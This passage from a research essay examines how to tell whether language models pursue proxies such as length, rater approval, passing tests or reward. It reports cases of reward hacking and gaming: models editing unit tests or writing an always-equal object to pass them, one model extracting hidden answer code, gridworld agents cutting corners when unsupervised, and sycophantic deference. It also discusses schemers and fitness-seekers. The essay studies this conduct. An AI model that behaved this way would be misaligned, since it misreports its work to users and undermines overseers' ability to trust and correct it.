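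A large developer could simply collect 50 times the data, but more data won't help if she measures quality with error. Say she has only a rating, G + e, where e is random error with variance s. Take a model that follows true quality and ignores length. Its preference is exactly G, and she fits it as a(G + e) + bP. Least squares then requires

a(1 + s) + br = 1
ar + b = r

and the solution is a = (1 − r²)/(1 + s − r²) and b = rs/(1 + s − r²). With r = 0.8 and s = 0.25, b is 0.2/0.61, or about 0.33. The model appears to put a substantial weight on length, though the true weight is zero. This happens because length contains some information about true quality that the rating misses. The model responds to true quality, so length helps to predict what it will choose.

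An error variance of 0.25 is not large, since a rating with that much error still has a correlation of 0.89 with true quality. The table keeps s at 0.25 and varies r for a model that follows quality alone. Its second column shows how much data is needed when there is no measurement error.

| Correlation r | Data needed, compared with r = 0 | Apparent weight on quality | Apparent weight on length |
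| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.3 times | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 times | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 times | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| 0.99 | 50 times | 0.07 | 0.92 |

A model that followed only length would score 0 on quality and 1 on length in every row. At r = 0.8, she could still distinguish it from the model in the table. At r = 0.99, she would have to distinguish a length score of 0.92 from one of 1, using data that give very imprecise estimates.

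A model that aims at quality but misjudges it can therefore look like one that pursues a proxy. If its errors are random, the expected weights are the same as in the table. If it tends to overrate long answers, the apparent weight on length rises further, and the researcher can't tell from these numbers whether the model wrongly counts length toward quality or pursues it as a second target.

She could correct for the error if she knew s. The usual way to estimate s is to collect several independent ratings of each answer and measure how much they differ. But raters who share a liking for long answers make the same mistakes, and their agreement makes the ratings look more accurate than they are. This also biases b in the other direction, because part of the model's preference for length is mistaken for a preference for quality, so a model that does pursue length may appear not to. The AI judges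 that favoured flattery would create the same problem for a study of sycophancy.

If r is zero, random error in the ratings no longer gives length a false weight, which is why it helps to rewrite answers so that they differ in only one feature.

### Is every feature suspect?

So far the researcher has known which proxy to look for. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) argues that in language almost any feature could be a proxy. The paper considers tasks in which a model labels a text, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. It holds that no single feature should help predict the label in a task that tests understanding of language. Formally, p(y | xᵢ) should be the same for every label y, whatever the feature xᵢ. The word "amazing" is more common in positive reviews, but a competent reader knows that it may be sarcastic or follow "not". By this standard,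 every correlation between a simple feature and the label is spurious.

They also show why real datasets don't meet the standard. Suppose half of all reviews containing "amazing" are negative, and whoever collects the data discards each of these negative reviews with probability q and draws another review. The share of positive reviews among those kept with the word is then 1/(2 − q), or 52.6% if q is 10%. Collecting more reviews in the same way doesn't bring the share back to 50% and only makes the imbalance easier to detect. About 1,400 reviews containing the word are enough to detect it at two standard errors.

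SNLI is a large dataset of sentence pairs, each labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Gardner and colleagues found that a very large number of its 28,000 distinct words were correlated with a label, including ordinary words such as "for" and "near". A model trained on the dataset had learned these correlations. When given single words without context, it assigned a label an average probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the words most strongly associated with that label than for those least associated with it. The researchers warn that one-word inputs are unnatural and may not show how the model treats the same words in a sentence.

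Frontier models write answers instead of choosing labels, so the argument applies to them only by analogy. But "the rater preferred this answer" is also a label, and raters' habits bias it, much as discarding reviews biases the labels in a dataset. Most features of the text will then correlate with a model's behaviour, so a correlation with any one feature is weak evidence that the model pursues it, and the number of possible proxies itself makes testing difficult.

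In reply, several researchers have agreed that such correlations are everywhere but denied that they are all alike. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, uses a toy grammar to show that a feature can be correlated with the label even if changing the feature would never change the label, and can be uncorrelated with the label even if changing the feature would change it. He concludes that finding the harmful correlations takes knowledge of the subject as well as statistics.

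*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that the label depends on some of the features that researchers call spurious. Removing "not" from "not worth seeing" reverses the verdict, although "not" on its own doesn't reveal the verdict. Length is often like this. Shortening a proof by cutting its key step makes it worse, but padding it doesn't make it better. A model that aims at good answers should write more for some questions than for others, and a researcher has to know how much more before she can blame any further length on a proxy.

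Developers can try to remove a correlation by balancing the data, but *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) warns that too little balancing leaves spurious correlations in place and too much discards meaningful signal. Singhal and colleagues saw both problems when they dropped pairs until longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. On RLCD, the new reward model's scores still correlated with length at 0.62. On WebGPT, the correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy at predicting human choices also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, which is lower than the 55.7% it would have scored by always picking the longer answer.

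## Can rewritten answers or specially built tasks pull them apart?

If length and quality go together in a researcher's set of answers, she can make new answers in which they don't. She might have a language model rewrite each answer to change only its length, or build a task in which the proxy and the goal call for different behaviour. Both methods separate the proxy from the goal, much as moving the coin did. But rewritten answers differ in more ways than she intended, and the special tasks are unlike the work people normally give a model.

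### Rewriting an answer and then rewriting it back

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a reward model prefers cheerful film reviews to gloomy ones. Comparing average scores could mislead her, because the gloomy reviews may also contain more typing errors. She could instead ask a language model to make each gloomy review cheerful and change nothing else. But *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4o, used as the rewriter, nearly always corrected typing errors too, whichever attribute it was told to change. The gain in reward then includes a gain from fewer typing errors.

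Their remedy is to rewrite each text a second time, back to its original state, and compare the two rewrites. Let R(y) be the reward for an answer y, and let Re(y, 1) and Re(y, 0) be versions of y rewritten to have an attribute or to lack it. For an answer that has the attribute, a single rewrite gives the estimate

R(y) − R(Re(y, 0))

and RATE replaces it with

R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)).

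The rewriter has corrected the spelling in both texts in the second line, so spelling does not contribute to the difference between them. For answers that lack the attribute, the directions are reversed.

To check RATE, the researchers chose an attribute that shouldn't matter, whether a review begins with a vowel, and added typos only to the reviews that did. One such review, with typos in 30% of its words, had a reward of −7.6. Rewriting it to begin with a consonant raised the reward to −5.6, and rewriting it back left the reward at −5.6. A single rewrite makes the opening vowel appear to lower the reward by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect. Across the whole set, the single-rewrite estimate's error grew as the researchers added more typos, but RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

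When they applied RATE to several leading reward models, length had a much smaller effect than a comparison of averages suggested. They think "length bias" in reward models may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons. This is a reason to be cautious about the correlations between reward and length that Singhal and colleagues reported, although those came from other reward models.

The proof that RATE is right on average needs two assumptions. The rewriter's side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and they must change the reward by the same amount whether or not the attribute is present. A side effect such as corrected spelling plausibly meets both. The assumptions are harder to meet when the attribute is length, because lengthening an answer means adding content and shortening it means removing content. Suppose lengthening always adds a useful example worth 1 point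 and shortening always removes one. A reward model that scores only examples will then score the longer text in every pair 1 point higher, and a second rewrite doesn't cancel this difference.

Correctness is even harder to change by rewriting. A rewriter can reliably turn a wrong answer into a right one only if it has the right answer, and the correction will often change the reasoning and level of detail too. Reber and colleagues concede that there is no ground truth for the quality of a rewrite, so someone has to read the rewrites and judge them.

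Later work has refined the rewriting without removing this problem. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) calls perfect counterfactual texts intractable and uses approximate ones to train reward models. For example, a language model makes an answer worse in one respect while changing little else. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a method that checks whether a feature applies to an answer and finds the relevant passage before making a small edit. Two language models scored the quality of rewrites from 50 pairs of answers, but one of them, GPT-5-mini, had also written the rewrites.

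Even a perfect rewrite would mainly show what a grader rewards. A researcher can give a reward model two answers that differ only in length, but a language model writes its own answers, so she can only change the prompt and see what it writes. If the reward model favours length, she has found a proxy worth testing for, but she hasn't shown that the language model pursues it. Reber and colleagues say it isn't clear how a reward model's sensitivities carry over to a model trained on it.

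### Comparing texts that already exist

She could try to avoid rewriting by comparing existing texts that match in everything except one attribute. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, illustrate the difficulty by asking whether polite emails get quicker replies than rude ones. An email's topic may affect both its tone and its reply time, so she should compare polite and rude emails on the same topic. She doesn't know every other feature that matters, and she can't guard against this by holding the whole text fixed, because two emails with exactly the same words can't differ in politeness.

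The condition that fails is called overlap. If A = 1 means that an email is polite, overlap requires

0 < P(A = 1 | whatever she holds fixed) < 1,

and once she holds the whole text fixed, this probability is either 0 or 1.

Gui and Veitch call the violation apparent because she doesn't need to hold everything fixed. Some words make an email polite but are otherwise unrelated to how soon the reply comes, so she can ignore them. Their method trains a language model to predict each email's reply time twice, once as if the email were polite and once as if it were rude. It then adjusts for those two predictions instead of the text. Emails with the same two predictions can still differ in tone, which restores the overlap.

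This works only if the text contains every common cause of the tone and the reply time, and if readers perceive the tone that the writer intended. Overlap must also hold for the parts of the text that still matter. If nearly every well-argued answer in a dataset is long, the arguments alone will predict the length almost perfectly, which is a real violation of overlap. She can detect this because the method estimates the probability in the condition above. But to fix it she needs long bad answers and short good ones, which she will usually have to write.

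### Unit tests that contradict the instructions

Programming tasks allow a sharper conflict between the proxy and the goal, because running the tests settles whether an answer satisfies the proxy. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took tasks from two coding benchmarks and changed the unit tests to contradict the written specification. In the one-off version, they changed one expected value, so a function that should return 4 had to return 5. In the conflicting version, they kept the original test and added the contradictory one, so the function had to return both values for the same input. In their standard prompt, they told the model not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if it found a faulty one. They counted every pass as cheating, since no correct solution could pass.

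On one-off tasks from SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software projects, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 48% and o3 39%. The Claude models mostly edited the test files, while the OpenAI models used more varied methods. In one case GPT-5 wrote an object that counted as equal to any string, which let it pass two tests that required different strings.

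A model that cheats on the one-off tasks could still be aiming at what the user wants. In real projects the description is sometimes out of date and the test is right, so the model could be trusting the wrong document. The conflicting tasks mostly rule out this explanation, because no sensible function returns two different values for the same input. GPT-5 still cheated on 54% of them, Opus 4.1 on 50% and o3 on 49%. These models may have believed, despite the instructions, that the user mainly wanted the tests to pass.

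On conflicting tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter algorithm problems, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% with a loosely worded prompt to 1% with the strictest. The rate with loose wording stayed above 85% when the researchers removed the explicit request to pass all the tests, so that request did not cause the high rate. On the SWE-bench tasks, letting the model flag a problem for a human and stop reduced GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. A model that had misjudged what the user wanted would cheat less when the request became clearer, but so would a model that was after a high score and took the strict wording as a sign that cheating would not earn one.

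Individual transcripts can be just as ambiguous. In one task, Opus 4.1 had to stop some database code from relying on outdated option names. The altered test required the outdated name to take priority, and Opus 4.1 wrote code that gave it priority, citing compatibility with older programs. Zhong and colleagues say it is unclear whether the model made up an excuse or misunderstood the task.

A pass is also weaker evidence of cheating than the design implies. When the researchers hid the tests, the cheating rate fell almost to zero, and most of the remaining passes seemed to come from code general enough to handle unexpected tests. Some of the altered test files were also broken. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) leaves out 54 of 348 one-off SWE-bench tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting ones because the altered file did not compile, used an undefined name or lacked a file it needed. Zhong and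 colleagues had checked that each altered test failed on both the original solution and an empty one, but a broken file would meet that condition because it fails on any solution, and a model that repaired it could be counted as cheating.

### Cheating on tasks that nobody made impossible

Newer models also take forbidden shortcuts when an honest solution exists. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) counts how many apparent passes on SWE-bench Pro, another set of software tasks, broke the rules.

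| Model | Passes that broke the rules | Passes examined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24% | 49 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73% | 49 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 11% | 36 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 2% | 104 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68% | 104 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 96 |

The Anthropic and OpenAI models worked on different numbers of tasks, so the rates are easier to compare within a company than between companies. At both companies, the rate rose steeply and then fell within a few releases, so one model's rate is a poor guide to its successor's. The fall is also hard to interpret. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had warned in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol that if future models misbehaved much less, they might have learned to evade detection.

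That report also shows how cheating can spoil a measurement of skill. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts a model as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same basic agent software. On one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

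| How METR treats the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. When a model takes a shortcut, the attempt doesn't show whether it could have done the task honestly. If evaluators count the attempt as a failure, they assume it couldn't, and if they discard the attempt, they lose data on several of the longest tasks. The skill check in a decorrelation test therefore becomes unreliable for the models that take shortcuts most often.

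### Games with a hidden score

The AI Safety Gridworlds are small grid games from 2017 with two scores. The agent receives the observed reward, and the hidden reward measures what the designers wanted. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted the games to text and tested four models from 2025 on them. Each model played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps. The table gives the average observed reward, followed by the hidden reward.

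| Game | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3 Instruct | Qwen3 Thinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Absent Supervisor: a short path costs observed reward only when a supervisor is present | 14.8 / 0.4 | 28.1 / 13.4 | 22.5 / 5.4 | 25.8 / 12.3 |
| Tomato Watering: a bucket makes dry tomatoes look watered | 10.7 / 3.6 | 13.3 / 3.4 | 5.0 / 5.0 | 7.8 / 3.8 |
| Boat Race: stepping back and forth over an arrow earns points without completing a lap | −19.0 / −14.0 | 9.4 / 12.7 | −19.9 / −9.1 | 24.1 / 48.4 |
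| Safe Interruptibility: the agent should not avoid a tile that may switch it off | −46.6 / −45.9 | −33.4 / −17.8 | −8.9 / 30.4 | −1.6 / 41.3 |

In the first game, every model earned far more observed reward than hidden reward, which looks like proxy pursuit. But the prompts described neither the objective nor the reward, because the researchers didn't want models to recognise the games and imitate safe behaviour. A model that took the short path may not have known it was forbidden.

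In Boat Race, GPT-5-mini got stuck stepping on and off one arrow tile and continued even after writing in its reasoning that it was oscillating. Çağatan and Zhao call this an exploit, but if GPT-5-mini was pursuing the reward, it was also doing so badly. It earned only 9.4 points of observed reward, while Qwen3 Thinking earned 24.1 by completing laps.

In Safe Interruptibility, Qwen3 Thinking had the best hidden score because it mistook the interruption tile, marked "I", for an item to collect and walked straight into it. When the game shut it down, the model concluded that the item "must have been picked up". A researcher who saw only the scores would have recorded that the model accepts interruption. Specially built tasks can therefore give false reassurance as well as false alarms, and researchers can't tell which has happened from the scores alone.

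The researchers also considered whether the models didn't know what to do. When they told Qwen3 Instruct to complete laps in Boat Race, its hidden reward rose from −9.06 to 21.96. They conclude that the gap is not mainly due to the prompt, because Qwen3 Thinking reached 48.42 without any stated goal. That comparison is weak evidence, since the instruction closed more than half the distance between the two models, and the rest could be because Qwen3 Thinking is better at the game. The original failure also doesn't look much like a successful exploit, since its observed reward was −19.94.

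Next, they trained four smaller models, Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. Before training, all four scored near the minimum, with no such gap between the observed and hidden rewards. After training, the 7-billion-parameter model earned about 25 observed and 10 hidden points in Absent Supervisor in two of three runs, and the 14-billion-parameter model earned about 40 and 25. In Boat Race, both earned about 22 observed points and almost no hidden ones. They tried more detailed feedback on individual steps, prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer record of past moves and a bonus for varied output, but none of these fixed the problem. The 14-billion-parameter runs on these two games stopped before training had fully converged.

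Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failures to poor exploration, because the models were competent enough to find a rewarding habit at once and never tried anything else. That explanation fits Boat Race, where completing laps would have earned more observed reward. It explains less in Absent Supervisor, where the short path earned more of the only reward used in training whenever the supervisor was away, so a model that had tried the safe path would still have had a reason to abandon it.

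A third game, Island Navigation, has no separate hidden reward, but it is still unclear what the models were pursuing. The smaller models learned to walk into the water. They seemed to mistake it for the goal, perhaps because reaching either one ended the episode. But drowning early also lost them fewer points than wandering about, so they may instead have learned to end the episode quickly.

### Deferring to a user for good reasons

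Sycophancy needs a different kind of test, because a user's opinion is evidence and changing an answer when the user disagrees is often sensible. It is hard to say how much that opinion should count. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's change of answer with the change that Bayes' rule would warrant given the model's own estimates.

Suppose a model has read half of a negotiation and puts the chance of a deal at 40%. It also estimates that a friendly next message is 60% likely if a deal is coming and 30% likely if not. After the friendly message, Bayes' rule gives

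P(deal | message) = (0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.57.

If the model's estimate rises from 57% to 75% when the user adds "I believe they will reach a deal", Bayes' rule applied to the message doesn't account for the 18-point rise. Because an opinion can carry information, the researchers also attribute the same belief to a named third party. If the model moves further when the belief is the user's own, they treat the additional movement as sycophancy.

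They tested this on forecasts of conversations, moral judgments and judgments of what is acceptable in different cultures. They measured shifts in log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), so that changes from different starting probabilities could be compared. Attributing the opinion to the user instead of the third party shifted Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters by 1.16, enough to raise a probability of 50% to 76%. The same change shifted Claude Haiku 4.5 by 0.07, enough to raise 50% to 52%. GPT-4o-mini shifted by 0.32 for the third party and only 0.08 more for the user, so most of its deference depended little on who held the opinion.

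The third party is an imperfect control because users often know more about their own situation than a stranger does, so a model may be right to give their opinions more weight. The comparison with Bayes' rule has a related problem. Its target, 57% in the example, is the same whether or not anyone has offered an opinion, so a model that gave reasonable weight to an informed user's opinion would be counted as making an error.

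The models' own estimates are also an unreliable basis for the calculation. Before anyone expressed an opinion, their answers typically missed the Bayesian figure by 20 to 45 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini's error rose from 20 to 42 points when the researchers asked how often it would call the outcome true in ten attempts, instead of asking for a probability. With errors this large, a small shift towards the user's opinion is hard to interpret.

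When a model had reacted too little to the evidence, the user's opinion sometimes moved it closer to the Bayesian answer. This matters for anyone who measures sycophancy by accuracy, because a model can become more accurate by shifting toward the user's opinion. If the model had already reacted too much, the opinion made its answer worse, but that is true by construction, since an answer that is already too high gets further from the target when it rises.

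*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) presents the same evidence in two ways, as a reference note and as something the user thinks, without using stated probabilities. Separately, it measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user merely suggests a wrong one and asks if it is sure. These tests distinguish giving in to pressure from responding to evidence, but they don't show whether a model gives in because it seeks approval or because it overestimates what the user knows.

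*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) reports the most direct attempt to remove approval. The researchers took questions that GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 could answer correctly, and added a claim supporting a wrong answer. All four models followed a credible source, such as an expert or a textbook, more often than they followed the user, and the more accurate the researchers said a source had been, the more often the models followed it. The researchers then told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false claim influenced the models about equally in both cases.

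This is evidence against approval-seeking and fits a model that gives unsupported claims too much weight, but it isn't conclusive. Both versions of the prompt said the score depended only on correctness, so neither gave the model a reason to seek approval. Training on human ratings may also have taught the model a general habit of agreeing with claims in the prompt. That habit would continue without an audience, just as the CoinRun agent kept running to the right without the coin.

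Shapira and colleagues also found that a low rate of sycophancy can mean a model is stubborn. In a set where half of the suggested answers were correct, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 78%. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the rates were 27% and 98%. Instructions against sycophancy reduced deference both to users and to trustworthy sources. A developer who selected only for resistance to users could end up with a model that also ignores good evidence.

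### Clean conflicts and ordinary work

Zhong and colleagues had to set tasks that no one could complete honestly, so that any pass would count as cheating. Ordinary tasks usually have a solution and roughly correct tests, and an impossible task may also make a model suspect that it is being tested. It is therefore unclear which of their figures, if any, reflects how often GPT-5 cheats in ordinary use. With the same one-off change to a test, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the software repairs and 2.9% of the algorithm problems. Fable 5's rate of rule-breaking varied as widely on tasks that no one had made impossible. It broke the rules in 73% of the passes examined on SWE-bench Pro and in none of 295 on MCP Atlas, a benchmark of tool use. Çağatan and Zhao, whose games are even further from ordinary use, leave it to future work to show that their results apply to coding agents.

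More realistic tasks make it harder to tell whether a model has cheated. When Zhong and colleagues had Claude models look for cheating in transcripts, they caught 86% to 89% of it on the algorithm problems but only 42% to 65% on the software repairs. In *ProgramBench* (2026), models had to rebuild whole programs from scratch. In one version, they had internet access and instructions not to cheat. A majority of nine AI judges flagged the three stronger models for cheating on 20% to 36% of tasks, mostly for looking up the source code. But the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of the tasks.

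## What happens when there are dozens of candidate proxies?

In Zhong and colleagues' impossible coding tasks, one proxy, passing the tests, conflicts with what the user asked for. But training could have taught a frontier model any of dozens of proxies, and a researcher who tests them all should expect some to match the model's behaviour by chance. Some candidates also lead to the same behaviour throughout training, so the researcher can't tell from a model's training scores which one it learned.

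### Where the candidates come from

Wang and colleagues sort reward hacking by what the model exploits, which can be a surface feature such as politeness, a shortcut such as a memorised solution pattern, a blind spot in the reward model or judge, or part of the task environment, such as test files and logs. The table groups the candidate proxies slightly differently and includes continued deployment as another.

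| Candidate | What the model would aim for | Why it goes with good answers in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Surface features | Length, lists, a confident tone | People who know a subject tend to write this way |
| Rater approval | A thumbs-up, or winning a comparison | Raters usually prefer correct answers |
| Test results | Passing the unit tests | Correct code passes fair tests |
| The grader's judgment | A high score from a reward model or AI judge | Developers built the grader to recognise good answers |
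| Continued deployment | Being the version that developers release | Developers tend to release versions that score well |

These candidates correlate with each other as well as with the goal. Raters often like long answers, reward models learn from raters, and developers look at scores when they decide what to release. If a model writes long answers even when the length makes them worse, it could be pursuing length, approval or the reward model's score. With 20 candidates, a researcher has to distinguish each proxy from the goal and also from the other proxies, which adds 190 pairs.

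### Motives that earn the same score

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from an AI safety research group, argues that several quite different motives could do equally well in training. People who worry about misaligned models often imagine one that wants reward. The essay's point is that the reasons for expecting such a model apply equally to models that want something close to reward. It calls this wider family fitness-seekers, and compares them with two other kinds of model that would also score well:

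- A reward-on-the-episode seeker wants a high score for the current episode, meaning all the actions that share a reward.
- A return-on-the-action seeker wants training to reinforce its current action, whatever happens to the other actions in the episode.
- A deployment influence seeker wants to shape how the deployed model behaves, even if that means giving up reward now.
- A schemer wants the same influence, but as a means to some further end.
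- A kludge has a patchwork of narrower aims that together happen to score well.

The difference between the first two is easiest to see in the mathematics. In basic reinforcement learning, training reinforces the action at step t in proportion to its return,

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ discounts later rewards. Suppose γ is 0.9 and an action can bring either 1 point now or 1.5 points five steps later. A model that wants the highest total for the episode waits for the 1.5 points. A model that wants the highest return takes the 1 point, because 0.9⁵ × 1.5 is only 0.89. But developers usually give a language model a single reward at the end of the episode, and Redwood Research points out that the two models then behave identically.

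Since the scores are tied, any prediction about which motive will emerge needs another basis. The essay suggests that a fitness-seeker may be more likely than a schemer because a schemer has to keep checking whether scoring well still serves its long-term goal. During training the answer is always yes, so the checking never changes the schemer's behaviour and might disappear. This argument from simplicity is speculative. The essay also describes its categories as idealised, and says it is far from certain that training will produce fitness-seekers, since a model with the intended goal might score almost as well.

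Developers could try to separate these motives with what the essay calls an honest test, in which they truthfully offer the model full control of its weights and training process inside an isolated container. A reward-on-the-episode seeker should set its own reward to the maximum, since it doesn't care about anything after the episode. A deployment influence seeker should decline, because accepting might stop the developers from deploying it. A model with the intended goal would presumably decline too, so a refusal is only weak evidence of the intended goal. The test also works only if the model believes the offer. If developers train the model until it passes, they may end up with a reward-seeker that distrusts such offers, or an influence seeker or schemer that the test is unlikely to catch.

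### False alarms

Other candidates do predict different behaviour, but testing them raises a statistical problem. Suppose a researcher measures how a model responds to one feature and calculates a p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if the feature had no effect. If she reports an effect whenever p is below 0.05, a feature with no effect will produce a false alarm 5% of the time.

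Now suppose she tests 20 features and none of them has any effect. If the tests are independent, the probability of no false alarms is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so she has a 64% chance of at least one. With 50 such tests, that chance rises to 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%, and she will get 2.5 false alarms on average.

Tests of related proxies are not independent, which makes it less likely that any of them gives a false alarm but more likely that several do at once. If 20 tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate, were perfectly correlated, all 20 would give a false alarm together 5% of the time. A researcher might mistake their agreement for strong evidence.

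### Two corrections

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 50 tests, a researcher reports an effect only if p is below 0.05/50, or 0.001. The chance of at least one false alarm is at most the sum of the chances for each test, which is 50 × 0.001 = 5%, no matter how the tests are correlated.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure allows some false alarms but limits their average share of the accepted candidates, called the false discovery rate, to a chosen level q. The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank k for which the p-value is at most kq/m. She then accepts every candidate up to that rank. The table applies both corrections to ten invented p-values at 5%.

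| Rank | Candidate | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Length | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | Agreement | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 3 | Lists | 0.016 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 4 | Confident tone | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 5 | Jargon | 0.030 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| 6 | Politeness | 0.045 | 0.005 | 0.030 |
| 7–10 | Four others | above 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.035–0.050 |

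Without a correction, she would report six effects. Bonferroni leaves two, and Benjamini-Hochberg leaves four. The four include lists, even though their p-value is just over the limit for their rank, because the candidate ranked below them meets its own limit.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to all 166 tests it reports, and 77 survive at q = 0.05. The largest surviving p-value is 0.0228, whereas Bonferroni would have required 0.0003. About four of the 77 could still be false positives, and the procedure can't identify them. Its guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively dependent in a particular sense. Positive dependence is plausible here, according to the paper, because tests within a run share questions and a starting model.

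Both corrections make real effects easier to miss. Suppose a feature's true effect is three times the standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in the estimate. The chance of detecting that effect among 50 tests depends on the cutoff.

| Rule | Cutoff for p | Chance of detecting the effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 0.05 | 85% |
| Benjamini-Hochberg, if it accepts ten candidates | 0.01 | 66% |
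| Bonferroni | 0.001 | 39% |

With Bonferroni, she would need about 2.1 times as much data to get back to 85% power. Without the extra data, she will miss this proxy more often than she finds it, so she shouldn't treat a negative result as evidence that the model ignores the feature. Benjamini-Hochberg makes more sense for drawing up a shortlist, where a few false entries do little harm, but Bonferroni is safer for a public claim that a model pursues one particular proxy.

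### One effect under several names

Neither correction stops a researcher from counting one real effect several times when the candidate features are correlated. Suppose a model responds only to length, and the measured effect of length is five standard errors. If lists have a correlation of 0.8 with length, a separate test of lists will show an effect of about four standard errors. Both pass the Bonferroni threshold for 50 tests, which is about 3.3 standard errors, so the researcher counts two proxies although there is only one. She can fit both features together, but, as with length and quality, she then needs much more data. If the two features are nearly duplicates, neither may look significant in the joint fit.

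The largest effect on a long list is also usually overstated, because a lucky error helps a candidate reach the top. If 50 features have no effect, the largest of the 50 estimates averages about 2.2 standard errors above zero. A real effect of two standard errors passes a Bonferroni correction for 50 tests only about 10% of the time, and the estimates that pass average 3.8 standard errors, nearly twice the true effect. A stricter cutoff increases the overstatement because an estimate needs a larger lucky error to pass.

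The number of tests is often larger than it looks. A researcher with 12 candidates, three wordings of the prompt, two graders and two ways of measuring the result has 144 possible tests, although her paper may report only 12. If she reports the best of the 12 versions for each candidate, a feature with no effect could give a false alarm up to 46% of the time, though the true figure would be lower because the versions share data. These choices can matter a great deal, as with GPT-5's cheating rates under different prompts. Even if she doesn't run every version, her false-alarm rate is above 5% if she would have tried another wording after a disappointing result.

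### Searching for candidates automatically

People who write their own list of candidates can include only proxies they have thought of. To avoid this limit, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) shows pairs of answers to a language model, which proposes principles that could explain people's choices. The method then groups and ranks the proposals. Later methods search further and check more of what they find.

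Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, start from the answers themselves. They turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and for each pair of answers they subtract one list from the other. A small network called a sparse autoencoder then learns 32 features that describe these differences, of which about four apply to any one pair. A language model reads five pairs where a feature is strong and describes the feature in words. Another language model uses that description to label 300 held-out pairs, and the researchers keep the description only if the labels correlate significantly with the feature after a Bonferroni correction.

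Across seven datasets, an average of 19.6 of the 32 descriptions passed, and 18 of those were distinct from each other. The held-out pairs confirm only that the descriptions fit the features, not that raters cared about them. The researchers then tested which features predicted people's choices when length was held constant. Of the 50 features they tested, the ten strongest from each of five datasets, 47 remained significant when they fitted each dataset's ten together. In a separate comparison, 43 of their 50 top features were significant, against 28 of 50 from *Inverse Constitutional AI*. When they put both methods' features into the same regression, the counts fell to 34 and 21, as expected if some features described the same preference in different words.

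The search found candidates that few people would have listed. In the Community Alignment data, answers that mentioned environmental sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win. The raters leaned to the left or centre, so hostility to the subject probably doesn't explain the result. Movva and colleagues think sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts, but a model could learn to avoid it even where it matters. In Anthropic's data, raters disliked answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question, which could teach a model to sound sure of itself. The researchers stress that these are correlations, but a model can learn a correlation whether or not it reflects what raters wanted.

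The number of candidates depends partly on how many features the method is set to use. With 32 features, it found 24 distinct ones in Community Alignment. With 128, it found 72, but also produced more duplicates.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) also checks whether a trained model uses the patterns that the search finds. A language model proposes surface patterns and writes each one as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. The researchers test the patterns on part of the data, using the Benjamini-Hochberg correction for multiple tests, then retest the successful ones on the rest and keep the ten best. Finally, a language model edits texts to remove a pattern without changing the correct label, and the researchers check whether the classifier's prediction changes. The classifiers are BERT and RoBERTa, which are small by today's standards. The two tasks are deciding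 whether one sentence follows from another and detecting toxic comments.

| Stage | Sentence pairs | Online comments |
| --- | --- | --- |
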